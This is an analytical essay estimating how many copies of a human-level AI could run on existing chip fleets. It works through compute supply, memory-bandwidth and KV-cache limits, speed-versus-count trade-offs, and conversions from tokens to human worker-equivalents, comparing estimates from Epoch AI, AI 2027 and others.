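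OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, largely on long contracts, so the number of copies they could add at short notice depends on how much more is available to rent. Money is probably a smaller obstacle than availability. At August 2025 contract prices of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, another million H100e would cost $11–14 billion a year and run 8 million copies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic's expansion, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. This supports Karnofsky's expectation that investors would pay to run a working human-level AI.

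Spare chips are harder to find. Epoch AI reports that the price of a chip-hour rose about 30% in 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much. Anthropic contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware's analysis of the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). When demand exceeds that capacity, Anthropic buys short-term compute, which usually costs more per unit.

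Companies occasionally rent out large blocks of computing power. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis with the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, along with part of the newer Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone could run 2.4 million copies. But SpaceXAI is a rival developer, and after the initial periods end in early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice.

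Some chips that run a developer's model are outside the developer's control. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, using up to a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI's whole fleet. Those chips would add to the number of copies in the world, but OpenAI probably couldn't reassign those chips to its own research.

### The world's stock

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI had 10–15% of the capacity in operation. The five medians in the table add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million. Much of the rest is used to recommend posts and advertisements, generate video or run smaller developers' models.

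Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the combined 8-bit speed of AI chips rose 2.6-fold in a year. A Russian news report on the finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, so the total a year later was about 31 million. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equal to another 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier.

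Any count of copies based on the world's stock of AI computing power needs a date, because the stock is growing quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that it will reach 100 million H100e by December 2027.

The next table uses the same computing power per copy for each possible starting point. The first three rows are single sites, which suggest how large a training cluster might be.

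| Chips counted | H100e | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's training cluster, late 2024 | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| Colossus 1 | 300,000 | 2.4 million |
| Project Rainier, an Amazon campus used by Anthropic, end of 2025 | 470,000 | 3.8 million |
| Anthropic's whole fleet, end of 2025 | 1.19 million | 9.5 million |
| OpenAI's whole fleet, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 14 million |
| World, running, end of 2025 | 16 million | 130 million |
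| World, sold by mid-2026 | 31 million | 250 million |

Counting Anthropic's whole fleet instead of just the Rainier campus multiplies the number of copies by 2.5, and counting every running chip in the world multiplies it by 34. For the worldwide count, every owner of AI chips would have to stop its current work and get access to the model, which couldn't happen on the first day. If a quarter of the world's chips switched to running copies, as Finnveden assumes, there would be 32 million copies at the end of 2025, still spread over many companies.

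Karnofsky's training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would occupy all 16 million H100e, at their full rated speed, for a year.

A single developer's share of the world's computing power may grow. Epoch AI gives an example in which two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples, so they would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the chip industry.

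### Equal H100e, unequal numbers of copies

Two fleets with the same number of H100e may run different numbers of copies, because the unit ignores memory. Li's comparison uses an index of how many requests a chip can handle at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and adds about 1,000 more. By this index, the capacity of the world's chips grew 4.6-fold in the same year that their 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips.

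By this index, a GB300, one of the Blackwell chips, can do the work of eight H200s. An H200 counts as one H100e, while a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5. So 100,000 H100e of GB300s, or 40,000 chips, could run about three times as many long-context copies as 100,000 H100e of H200s. The index describes what the hardware could do in theory. When Epoch AI tested it with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted output. Even so, if a fleet of new chips can run eight copies per H100e, a fleet of older ones can probably run fewer.

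### How developers divide their chips

The counts above use every chip to run copies. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D (research and training). Half of its fleet is about 900,000 H100e, enough to run about 7 million copies. Epoch AI assumed a similar share for inference, 44%, in its worker estimate. In 2024, OpenAI used a larger share for R&D, mostly for experiments rather than the final training runs of the models it released.

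Anthropic devotes less to customers. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving them took at most 27% of its $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, compared with at most 44% a year earlier. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models, and the rest may have gone to free access. These figures are partly the outlet's own estimates, and they are shares of spending, not of chips. The company's own use of Claude is also inference, so part of the 66% already goes to running copies.

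These figures make an older guess look too high. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* assumes that a developer uses about 60% of its compute for serving customers, 20% for its largest training run, 10% for experiments and 10% for everything else. The magazine calls its numbers "extremely rough guesses".

A training run can use a small share of a developer's compute for the year and still occupy many of its chips while it lasts. For example, a run that uses an eighth of the year's compute in three months occupies half the developer's chips during that time. When the run ends, the developer could use those chips to run copies of the AI or for other work.

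### What else the chips could do

Training the next model would compete with running copies for computing power. Inference Magazine asks where a developer would train that model if the cluster that trained the last one were busy running copies. The developer could delay the training run, and a three-month delay on a cluster the size of Rainier would allow about 940,000 copy-years of work. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much the copies could improve the next model in the meantime.

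A developer that turned customers away would lose a lot of revenue. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or almost $7 earned for each dollar spent. Its customers already wanted more than it could supply, and Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. But if customers are paying to use the human-level model, the chips that serve them are running copies of it. Those copies count toward the total at work in the world, but not toward the number working for the developer.

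The third use, experiments, matters most if the developer wants its copies to do AI research. Inference Magazine argues that AI laboratories are short of computing power for experiments, not of researchers. It reasons that salaries are small compared with the cost of a cluster, so a laboratory with idle chips would hire more people to use them. The magazine quotes Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, who guessed that the Gemini programme would go about five times faster with ten times more computing power. A human researcher needs computing power only for experiments, but a copy also needs it to run, which leaves less for experiments. The magazine concludes that a laboratory should run no copies if their ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers.

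That conclusion is too strong if each copy needs little compute. At eight per H100e, 100,000 copies take 12,500 H100e, or 1.4% of the 900,000 that OpenAI had for R&D. If Douglas's guess also holds for small changes, research speed rises with the 0.7th power of compute (since 10^0.7 is about 5), and losing 1.4% of the compute slows research by about 1%. The copies could probably make up for that by finding bugs alone.

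The argument gets stronger as the number of copies grows. If the developer uses half of its R&D compute for copies, it can run 3.6 million, but research slows by 38% because there are fewer experiments. The copies would have to make the remaining experiments 1.6 times as productive to make up for this. Each copy would also have only an eighth of an H100 for its own experiments, compared with about nine H100s when there were 100,000 copies. At some point, another copy adds less to research than the experiments its compute could have run. If each copy needs a hundred times as much compute, this happens with far fewer copies, because even 100,000 would need 1.25 million H100e, more than the whole R&D allocation.

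Inference Magazine concedes that better judgement could get around the shortage. A copy that can predict which experiments will fail saves the compute they would have used. If better choices raised the share of experiments that lead to an improvement from one in ten to one in five, the laboratory could find just as many improvements with half as many experiments. The magazine doubts that judgement can improve this much, since the best researchers already have decades of experience and a change that helps a small model can harm a large one. But even if the copies do have much better judgement, choosing experiments well may take only a few thousand of them, and the developer might still prefer to spend most of its R&D compute on running those experiments.

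## The trade-off between more copies and faster copies

The copy counts for whole fleets are based on each copy writing 50 tokens a second, but an operator can use the same chips to run many slow copies or a few fast ones. The number and speed of the copies depend largely on the chips' memory, which a count based on FLOP leaves out.

### Why writing speed depends on memory

Operators batch many copies together because a chip writing for only one spends nearly all its time reading parameters from memory. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that an H100 serving one copy uses about 1/295 of its arithmetic capacity. The limit is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of chip designs, bandwidth limits how fast a chip writes an answer, while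 arithmetic limits how fast it processes the prompt.

Engineers call each copy's working memory the KV cache. A model passes every token through a stack of layers, and in each layer it saves two lists of numbers, the keys and the values, to consult when it writes later tokens. Singh gives the size for one copy:

cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens of context × bytes per number

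Llama-3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, which are parallel units that retrieve information from the earlier text. For each token, every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, at 2 bytes per number. That makes 327,680 bytes per token, or 42 GB for a context of 128,000 tokens.

At every step, the chip reads the shared parameters once and every copy's cache as well:

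time per token = (parameter bytes + copies × cache bytes per copy) ÷ memory bandwidth

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study by Nvidia researchers, uses this formula whenever reading takes longer than arithmetic, and adds the time chips spend exchanging results.

With long contexts, a bigger batch stops helping. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. At 100,000 tokens of context, each copy's cache takes 36 GB and the parameters take 244 GB, so with more than seven copies the chips spend most of their reading time on caches. An H100 can read about 92 such caches a second, so it can write at most 92 tokens a second in total, however many copies share it. Its arithmetic units could handle about 4,000. A FLOP-based count at 20% utilisation would give 800 tokens a second, almost nine times the real maximum.

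### Slower copies don't make room for more

A chip's memory capacity, the number of bytes it can hold, also limits the number of copies. *FlashAccel* (2026) considers Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on one H100 with 80 GB of memory. The parameters take 64 GB. A context of 8,000 tokens takes about 2 GB, so the remaining 16 GB hold the contexts of eight copies. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory, so each of the eight copies generates about 41 tokens a second. At that speed, and again assuming 20% utilisation, the FLOP-based formula gives about 75 copies on the same chip.

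That formula also implies that there could be five times as many copies running at 8 tokens a second, roughly reading pace, as at 41. But each slower copy takes up just as much memory, so the chip still holds only eight. An operator can get round this by having copies take turns, moving the cache of a copy that is waiting for something into ordinary server memory or onto a disk and bringing it back later. The copies that are writing must still have their caches on the chip. *LoomKV* (2026) found that extra storage outside the chip did not help requests that were waiting for space on it.

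This is consistent with Erdil's claim that memory capacity rarely constrains efficient serving on Nvidia hardware, because he has higher speeds in mind. An H100 runs out of capacity first below 41 tokens a second, but above that speed it can't read its whole memory between one token and the next, so bandwidth runs out first.

Longer contexts reduce the number of copies that a given set of chips can serve. Davies and colleagues modelled Llama-3.1 405B on 128 chips similar to Nvidia's Blackwell. With 4,000 tokens of context, the chips could serve about 12,000 copies at 28 tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens, they could serve about 380 at 42 tokens a second. The number of copies falls roughly in proportion to the increase in context length, although the arithmetic per token only about doubles. Epoch AI acknowledge this problem in a note to their estimate of 7 million digital workers. Their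 method would treat long contexts as lower utilisation, and they suggest that a better method might count the laboratories' total memory bandwidth directly.

Chips with the same rated speed can also perform very differently in tests. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens a second per chip when each user received 50, or about 20 copies. The H100 also counts as one H100e, but SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports only 74 tokens a second per chip at the same user speed, or 1.5 copies. The tests used different software on different dates, so the chips can't account for the whole 13-fold gap, but memory probably accounts for a lot of it. At 8 bits each, the model's 671 billion parameters take 671 GB, which is more than the 640 GB in a server with eight H100s but fits in the 1,128 GB of eight H200s.

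DeepSeek, the Chinese company that makes R1, ran its own service more slowly and fitted in more copies. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the company's figures for one day in February 2025, when the service generated 168 billion tokens, at 20 to 22 tokens a second per request, on an average of 1,814 H800s (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market). That is about 93,000 copies running at once, or 51 per chip. But the average context was only about 5,000 tokens, and an agent in the middle of a long job would need far more. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays real coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at a required speed, per megawatt of power. Nvidia's Blackwell systems scored well above the previous generation.

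### AI 2027's calculation for one chip

Romeo Dean's compute forecast, published with AI 2027, is unusual in starting from memory. Dean imagines a chip that a leading developer might design for itself by 2027, with 17.8 TB of memory and a bandwidth of 720 TB per second, 200 times that of an H100. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take 5 TB at 4 bits each. Dean sets aside another 1.8 TB for miscellaneous uses and concludes that the remaining 11 TB can hold the caches of 440 copies, each with a context of 20,000 tokens. The chip must read all 16 TB of parameters and caches to generate one token for every copy, so each copy runs at 45 tokens per second. A thousand such chips would run 440,000 copies.

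The figure of 440 doesn't follow from the dimensions Dean gives for the model, which has 250 layers and a width of 50,000 numbers. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per number:

2 × 250 × 50,000 × 20,000 × 0.5 bytes = 250 GB per copy

11 TB holds 44 copies if each copy's cache takes 250 GB. Fitting 440 copies would require caches of 25 GB. Dean must have either assumed a tenfold compression without stating it or made a tenfold error.

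Several existing techniques could supply the missing factor. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) reports an eightfold saving for Llama-3-70B. Groups of ten heads would give exactly Dean's 25 GB. Multi-head latent attention saves more by storing a short summary in place of the full keys and values. The same paper reports a 57-fold reduction for DeepSeek-V3. The table shows how many copies would fit in the memory of 1,000 chips under each assumption.

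| Cache | Size at 20,000 tokens | Copies at 20,000 tokens | Copies at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, 16 bits | 1 TB | 11,000 | 2,200 |
| Uncompressed, 4 bits | 250 GB | 44,000 | 8,800 |
| 4 bits, eightfold compression | 31 GB | 350,000 | 70,000 |
| 4 bits, tenfold (AI 2027) | 25 GB | 440,000 | 88,000 |
| 4 bits, 57-fold | 4.4 GB | 2.5 million | 500,000 |

The last column uses the 100,000 tokens that Nesov estimated for a request to a 2025 reasoning model. A context of that length cuts Dean's count to 88,000 even with the compression.

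Tenfold compression seems a fair assumption, and perhaps a cautious one. It leaves a cache of 1.25 MB per token, more than twice the 516 KB that *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) lists for Llama-3.1 405B. Compression has also improved since Dean wrote in April 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a cache about 2% of the size of a common grouped-query design at a context of a million tokens, and the main cache in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) takes 890 bytes per token. The cache of a human-level system might not compress as well, though. V4.1-Flash is much smaller than Dean's model, with 16 billion active parameters when generating text, and DeepSeek concedes that it trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

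With caches this small, arithmetic becomes the limit again, and Dean's calculation leaves arithmetic out. He rates his chip at 100 H100s, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 16 bits. If each halving of precision doubles the speed, that becomes 4 × 10¹⁷ at 4 bits. His 440 copies need:

440 copies × 45 tokens per second × 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per token = 3.96 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

These copies would use 99% of the chip's rated speed. Erdil assumes that chips sustain at most 70% in practice, which would slow each copy to about 32 tokens a second. The 2.5 million copies in the table's last row would fit in memory, but they would share the same computing capacity and write at most 8 tokens a second each. Compressing the cache by more than a factor of about ten on this chip therefore divides the same total output among more copies.

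### The price of speed

Dean's fast configuration spreads the model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on each group, for a total of 1,000 copies on the 1,000 chips. Each step reads 5 TB of parameters and 0.25 TB of caches (again 25 GB per copy). Ten chips together can read 7,200 TB per second, so each copy generates about 1,350 tokens per second.

| | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Total tokens per second |
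|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, as published | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Fast, as published | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |
| Slow, no compression | 44,000 | 45 | 2 million |
| Fast, no compression | 1,000 | 960 | 0.96 million |

In the published version, making each copy 30 times as fast reduces total output by 93%. Without compression, making each copy 21 times as fast reduces it by only half, because the slow copies were already using most of the bandwidth for their own caches. With better compression, the operator therefore gives up more of the slow copies' output to get faster copies.

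Dean's figure of 1,350 tokens a second is optimistic because it assumes that communication between the ten chips causes no bottleneck. At that speed, each token takes 0.74 milliseconds. Erdil counts four exchanges of data per layer, so a model with 250 layers needs 1,000 exchanges for each token, one after another. On H100s, each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, which alone would keep a copy below 150 tokens a second. Davies and colleagues assume much faster links, with three exchanges per layer at 0.2 microseconds each, and Dean's copies would then still reach about 1,100 tokens a second. The fast configuration therefore depends on quicker exchanges between chips as well as more bandwidth.

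Speculative decoding can make each copy faster with little loss of total output. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step, so it reads its parameters once for several tokens instead of once for each. Erdil estimates that this would speed up Llama-3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second at about the same cost per token, if the large model accepts 80% of the drafted tokens.

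### When fast copies are worth more

Extra copies can't speed up a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. Suppose the longest such chain in a research project takes 100 million tokens. However many copies are running, the chain takes 26 days at 45 tokens a second and 21 hours at 1,350. If the whole project needs 1 trillion tokens, Dean's fast fleet finishes it in about 9 days and his slow fleet in 26. If the project needs 10 trillion, the slow fleet still takes 26 days, but the fast fleet takes 86 because it produces far fewer tokens per second in total.

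The break-even point is the fast fleet's total output divided by the speed of one slow copy:

1.35 million ÷ 45 = 30,000

The slow fleet finishes first only if the project can keep an average of more than 30,000 slow copies usefully busy over its longest chain. Checking millions of contracts easily meets that condition. Developing a mathematical theory probably doesn't, because each new question depends on the answer to the previous one. With the uncompressed figures, the break-even point drops to about 21,000 copies.

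Speed helps less when a copy spends much of its time waiting. If half of a slow copy's time is spent waiting for tests or experiments, writing 30 times as fast gets the job done less than twice as fast. This matters for AI research, where experiments compete with the copies for chips. Dean guesses that a developer automating its research in 2027 would value faster copies and more copies about equally, and would lean towards faster copies in 2028 as additional copies became less useful.

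Current prices show that some customers value speed highly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic charged up to six times its standard rate for the same model at 2.5 times the speed. At six times the rate, a fast copy writing continuously would cost as much as 15 standard copies. The premium doesn't measure the hardware used, since a company can charge whatever customers will pay. Anthropic's *Fast mode* page now lists $40 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with $150 for Opus 4.6 at launch. Erdil infers from commercial prices and speeds in 2024 that a token's value to customers rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so doubling the speed makes a token worth eight times as much.

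Many of those customers are presumably people waiting at a screen, and copies working on their own may need speed less. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and the standard speed for long autonomous runs. A developer with a human-level AI could likewise run most of its chips at the slow setting and keep a few groups at the fast one for steps that hold up the rest.

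## Converting machine output into human workers

Converting a fleet's output into workers requires deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. The general formula used an invented value of 10 tokens per second of human work. Epoch AI tried to base that number on evidence in its October 2025 estimate for OpenAI. The median estimate is 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

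### OpenAI's tokens per day

Epoch AI put OpenAI's total computing power at 1.1 million H100e and assumed that 44% of it, about 480,000 H100e, ran models for users. At 5–30% utilisation, those chips do around 10²⁵ FLOP of useful arithmetic a day. GPT-5 takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the daily output is between:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) = 17 trillion tokens

10²⁵ ÷ 10¹¹ = 100 trillion tokens

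The article rounds this to 10–100 trillion tokens a day and then checks it against usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, which suggests about 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that comes to 16 trillion tokens a day. The article assumes that other companies' software, which uses the model through OpenAI's paid interface (the API), adds a quarter to this, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gives a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

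The usage figure matches only the low end of the hardware range, and it depends heavily on the figure of 4,000 tokens per message. That is about 3,000 words, far longer than most chat replies, so it presumably includes reasoning that users never see. At 1,000 tokens per message, the total would be 5 trillion tokens. The usage figure also measures what customers asked for, while the hardware range estimates how much the chips could produce.

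Epoch AI also compares its median with Google's 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day (the article gives 35 trillion). This is weak support for the median, because Google counts tokens "processed", which probably includes text its models only read. The comparison also dates quickly, since Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence* cites a Google figure of over 3.2 quadrillion a month for May 2026, or more than 100 trillion a day.

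### Two measures of a working day

One way to convert tokens into workers is to ask how many tokens would fill a person's thoughts. Epoch AI uses a thinking speed of 380 words per minute, because people think far more words than they speak or write. Over an eight-hour day:

380 × 60 × 8 ÷ 0.75 = about 240,000 tokens

Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

The other way is to measure how many tokens the model uses to finish a job. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had people and models attempt the same software tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so the same 19 trillion tokens would equal 2.4 to 24 million workers.

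| Conversion | Tokens per hour of human work | Tokens per second of human work | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking pace | 30,000 | 8 | 80 million |
| Software tasks, low token use | 100,000 | 28 | 24 million |
| Software tasks, high token use | 1 million | 278 | 2.4 million |
| Implied by the combined median | 340,000 | 94 | 7 million |

The results differ because, on a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 used roughly 3 to 33 times as many tokens as an hour of human thinking would fill. A model working on software has to write out every command and file change, and often a long chain of reasoning before each one. A programmer can see that a line is wrong without putting the thought into words.

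The task-based conversion is the better guide to labour because it connects tokens to finished work. Thinking pace measures only how quickly someone thinks in words, and even that is uncertain. AI 2027 equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words per second, which implies a human pace of 600 words a minute and would reduce the 80 million estimate to 50 million. Barak's 2022 guess of 100,000 to 1 million tokens an hour exactly matches the range for GPT-5.

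Epoch AI keeps both conversions because the ratio varies by task, but its median of 7 million gives little weight to the one based on thinking pace. The geometric midpoint of the task-based range is 7.6 million. The geometric mean of that figure and the thinking-pace estimate of 80 million would be about 25 million.

At the median of 19 trillion tokens a day, the number of copies also differs from the number of human workers they can match. That output is 220 million tokens a second, enough for 4.4 million copies running at 50 tokens per second each. If a person's work is counted as 94 tokens per second, each copy works at about half a person's pace. But because it runs 24 hours a day, it does about 1.6 working days' worth of work every day.

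### The brain-based count

Dividing the same computing power by Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain gives a much smaller number:

10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds) = about 116,000

Epoch AI rounds 116,000 to 100,000 and calls it "around 500× smaller" than its own estimate, but its median of 7 million is only 60 times 116,000. A ratio of 500 would fit a median of about 50 million, as would the phrase "tens of millions of digital workers" in the article's subtitle as it appears in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The ratio and the subtitle are probably left over from a version with a higher median.

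Even the factor of 60 is uneven, because the brain-based count assumes each simulated brain runs all day, while the token-based count assumes only eight hours of work per person. If the simulated brains also worked in eight-hour shifts, the same chips would supply 350,000 workers, and the gap would shrink to a factor of 20. At a person's thinking pace, GPT-5 needs roughly 225 times less computation than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but it uses about 11 times as many tokens as thinking at that pace would produce, and dividing 225 by 11 gives the factor of about 20.

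### Harder tasks, failures and checking

METR's tasks are software problems, and the token figures describe work GPT-5 can do. A human-level AI would also do work GPT-5 can't, and those tasks may take more tokens per human hour because they require more context or involve more false starts. If the average rose to 10 million tokens per human hour, the chips counted in the 7 million estimate would supply only 240,000 workers.

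Failed attempts can also increase the computation needed to finish a job. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per success on average, which would reduce the 7 million figure to 3.5 million if the token figures cover only successful runs. The loss depends on how early someone notices a mistake. Suppose a day's job has eight steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. If a test can catch each error before the next step begins, the job takes an average of ten step attempts. If nobody can detect an error until the end, 17% of complete runs succeed, and the job takes six full runs on average.

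Checking may need people as well as computation. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents had completed successfully over six months. If each hour of machine work took a person only six minutes to check, 7 million digital workers would need 700,000 full-time checkers. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI laboratories have around 10,000 staff combined. At that rate, they could check the work of 100,000 digital workers if they did nothing else. A developer could have other copies do the checking, but that would use tokens too.

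### The text that agents read

The estimate counts tokens the model writes, but agents read far more than they write. *Compute as People*, a blog post with its own estimate of digital workers, quotes figures from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In an eight-hour run, an agent read about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000. The post also quotes a cost of about $123 per run, compared with about $1,855 for a human expert.

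Most of that reading is repetition, because an agent's software sends the whole conversation so far back to the model at each step. The model can reuse its stored working memory instead of processing the text again. Such cached text makes up more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. A consultancy found that 96% of the input to its own coding agents was old conversation.

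The next table applies these shares to the RE-Bench run. It counts each new token read the same as a token written and does not count cached tokens. It also treats one run as one human working day, which may overstate the agent's productivity.

| What counts toward the cost | Tokens per run | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Written tokens only | 0.5 million | 38 million |
| Written tokens and 4% of input | 1.7 million | 11 million |
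| 15% of all tokens | 4.4 million | 4.3 million |
| All tokens, with no caching | 29.5 million | 640,000 |

The last row is too pessimistic even without caching, because chips process a block of input more efficiently than they generate output. The other rows may be too optimistic, because cached text still takes up the chips' memory and bandwidth.

### Running around the clock

The 7 million estimate counts three shifts a day, so at any given moment the chips behind it are doing the work of 2.3 million people. But it leaves out weekend work. A copy that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, enough to cover 4.2 jobs at the standard 40 hours, which would raise the estimate to 9.8 million.

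To benefit from copies that can work at night, the developer needs enough work to keep them busy. An agent that finishes at 7 p.m. and needs approval to continue may sit idle until morning. Heavy use of parallel agents wasn't typical in 2026 even inside OpenAI, where the users who regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day were at the 99th percentile of daily users. Copies assigned to long research projects could probably run through the night more easily than copies assisting office workers.

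### Two estimates for the whole world

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, arrives at 6.8 million workers. This looks like confirmation of the 7 million, but it covers the whole world. The post assumes a stock of AI chips equal to 6 million H200s, with 60% of them running models. A server with eight chips writes 3,000 tokens a second at full load, and the post halves this to leave room for peaks in demand. Each digital employee needs 100 tokens a second:

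3.6 million chips ÷ 8 × 1,500 ÷ 100 = 6.75 million

*Compute as People* uses prices to estimate that AI could do the work of 8 million people worldwide. In METR's tests, work that would take a person 13 hours cost about $80 in API use, or roughly $6 per human hour. An H100 rented for twice that per hour on Amazon's cloud, so the post equates an hour of expert work with half an hour on an H100. The estimate assumes that all 4 million H100e installed by the end of 2024 were running models.

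The three estimates are easier to compare in chip-hours per hour of human work. For OpenAI this is 480,000 × 24 ÷ (7 million × 8), or 0.21. An H200 counts as one H100e.

| Estimate | H100e running models | Chip-hours per human hour | Workers at any moment | Workers counting three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, OpenAI only | 480,000 | 0.21 | 2.3 million | 7 million |
| 01.me, world | 3.6 million | 0.53 | 6.8 million | 20 million |
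| *Compute as People*, world | 4 million | 0.50 | 8 million | 24 million |

The world estimates start with about eight times as many chips, but they use about two and a half times as much chip time per hour of work and count each stream as one worker instead of three. These differences nearly cancel, so all three headline figures are close to 7 million.

01.me and Epoch AI use similar token counts for a day's work. 01.me's 100 tokens a second comes to 2.9 million over eight hours, and Epoch AI's OpenAI estimate implies 2.7 million. They disagree about hardware speed, which 01.me puts at 188 tokens a second per chip and Epoch AI at 458 per H100 equivalent (H100e). 01.me's figure of 3,000 tokens a second per server may be too low, since SemiAnalysis measured more than twice that on H200s, though with DeepSeek R1 at half the speed per user. 01.me's figure for the world's stock of chips also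 looks too small. Using the 16 million H100e that were probably running at the end of 2025 would raise its estimate from 6.8 million to 18 million.

The half chip-hour estimate in *Compute as People* is less certain than its agreement with the other post suggests. Contract prices in 2025 were nearer $1.50 per chip-hour than the $12 the post implies. At $1.50, $6 would pay for four chip-hours, and the 8 million workers would fall to 1 million. But an API price also includes the seller's margin. If the developer took in almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, as Anthropic did in early 2026, $6 of sales would pay for only about 0.6 chip-hours, which is close to the original estimate because the two errors roughly offset each other.

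01.me adds that a digital employee can produce 10 to 100 times as much code or writing as a person, so its 6.8 million digital employees might do the work of 68 to 680 million people. At 100 tokens a second, each would have to complete an hour of human work with 3,600 to 36,000 tokens. GPT-5 needed at least 100,000 on METR's tasks, so the claim is hard to accept for anything beyond routine drafting.

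The two posts also differ in their forecasts for 2027. *Compute as People* expects the cost of running models to keep falling at least tenfold a year, which would provide enough computing power for all of the world's roughly 1 billion knowledge workers by then. 01.me expects 12.5 million digital workers that year, because it assumes that developers will use every efficiency gain to make models more capable. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* finds that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. But the first human-level AI will be a new level of performance, so 01.me's assumption fits its first day better.

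### The 2026 estimates

Epoch AI now estimates that OpenAI's fleet is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. Using that figure in the 2025 calculation raises its median to about 11 million, assuming that the share of the fleet used for inference, the model size and the tokens per task haven't changed.

Epoch AI's newer work instead counts AI agents. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers are likely to ship from 2025 through 2027, since this memory limits how many AI chips the industry can make. It converts that memory into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips and estimates that they could serve 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models. Li and Bye warn that construction delays could keep some of the chips out of use for longer.

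These figures count copies worldwide, so they neither replace nor confirm the estimate of 7 million workers for OpenAI. Converting them into workers requires knowing how fast each copy writes and how many tokens an hour of human work takes. If each copy wrote 50 tokens a second and human work took 94 tokens a second, 33 to 171 million copies would do the work of 18 to 91 million people at any moment, or of 53 to 270 million people working in three shifts.

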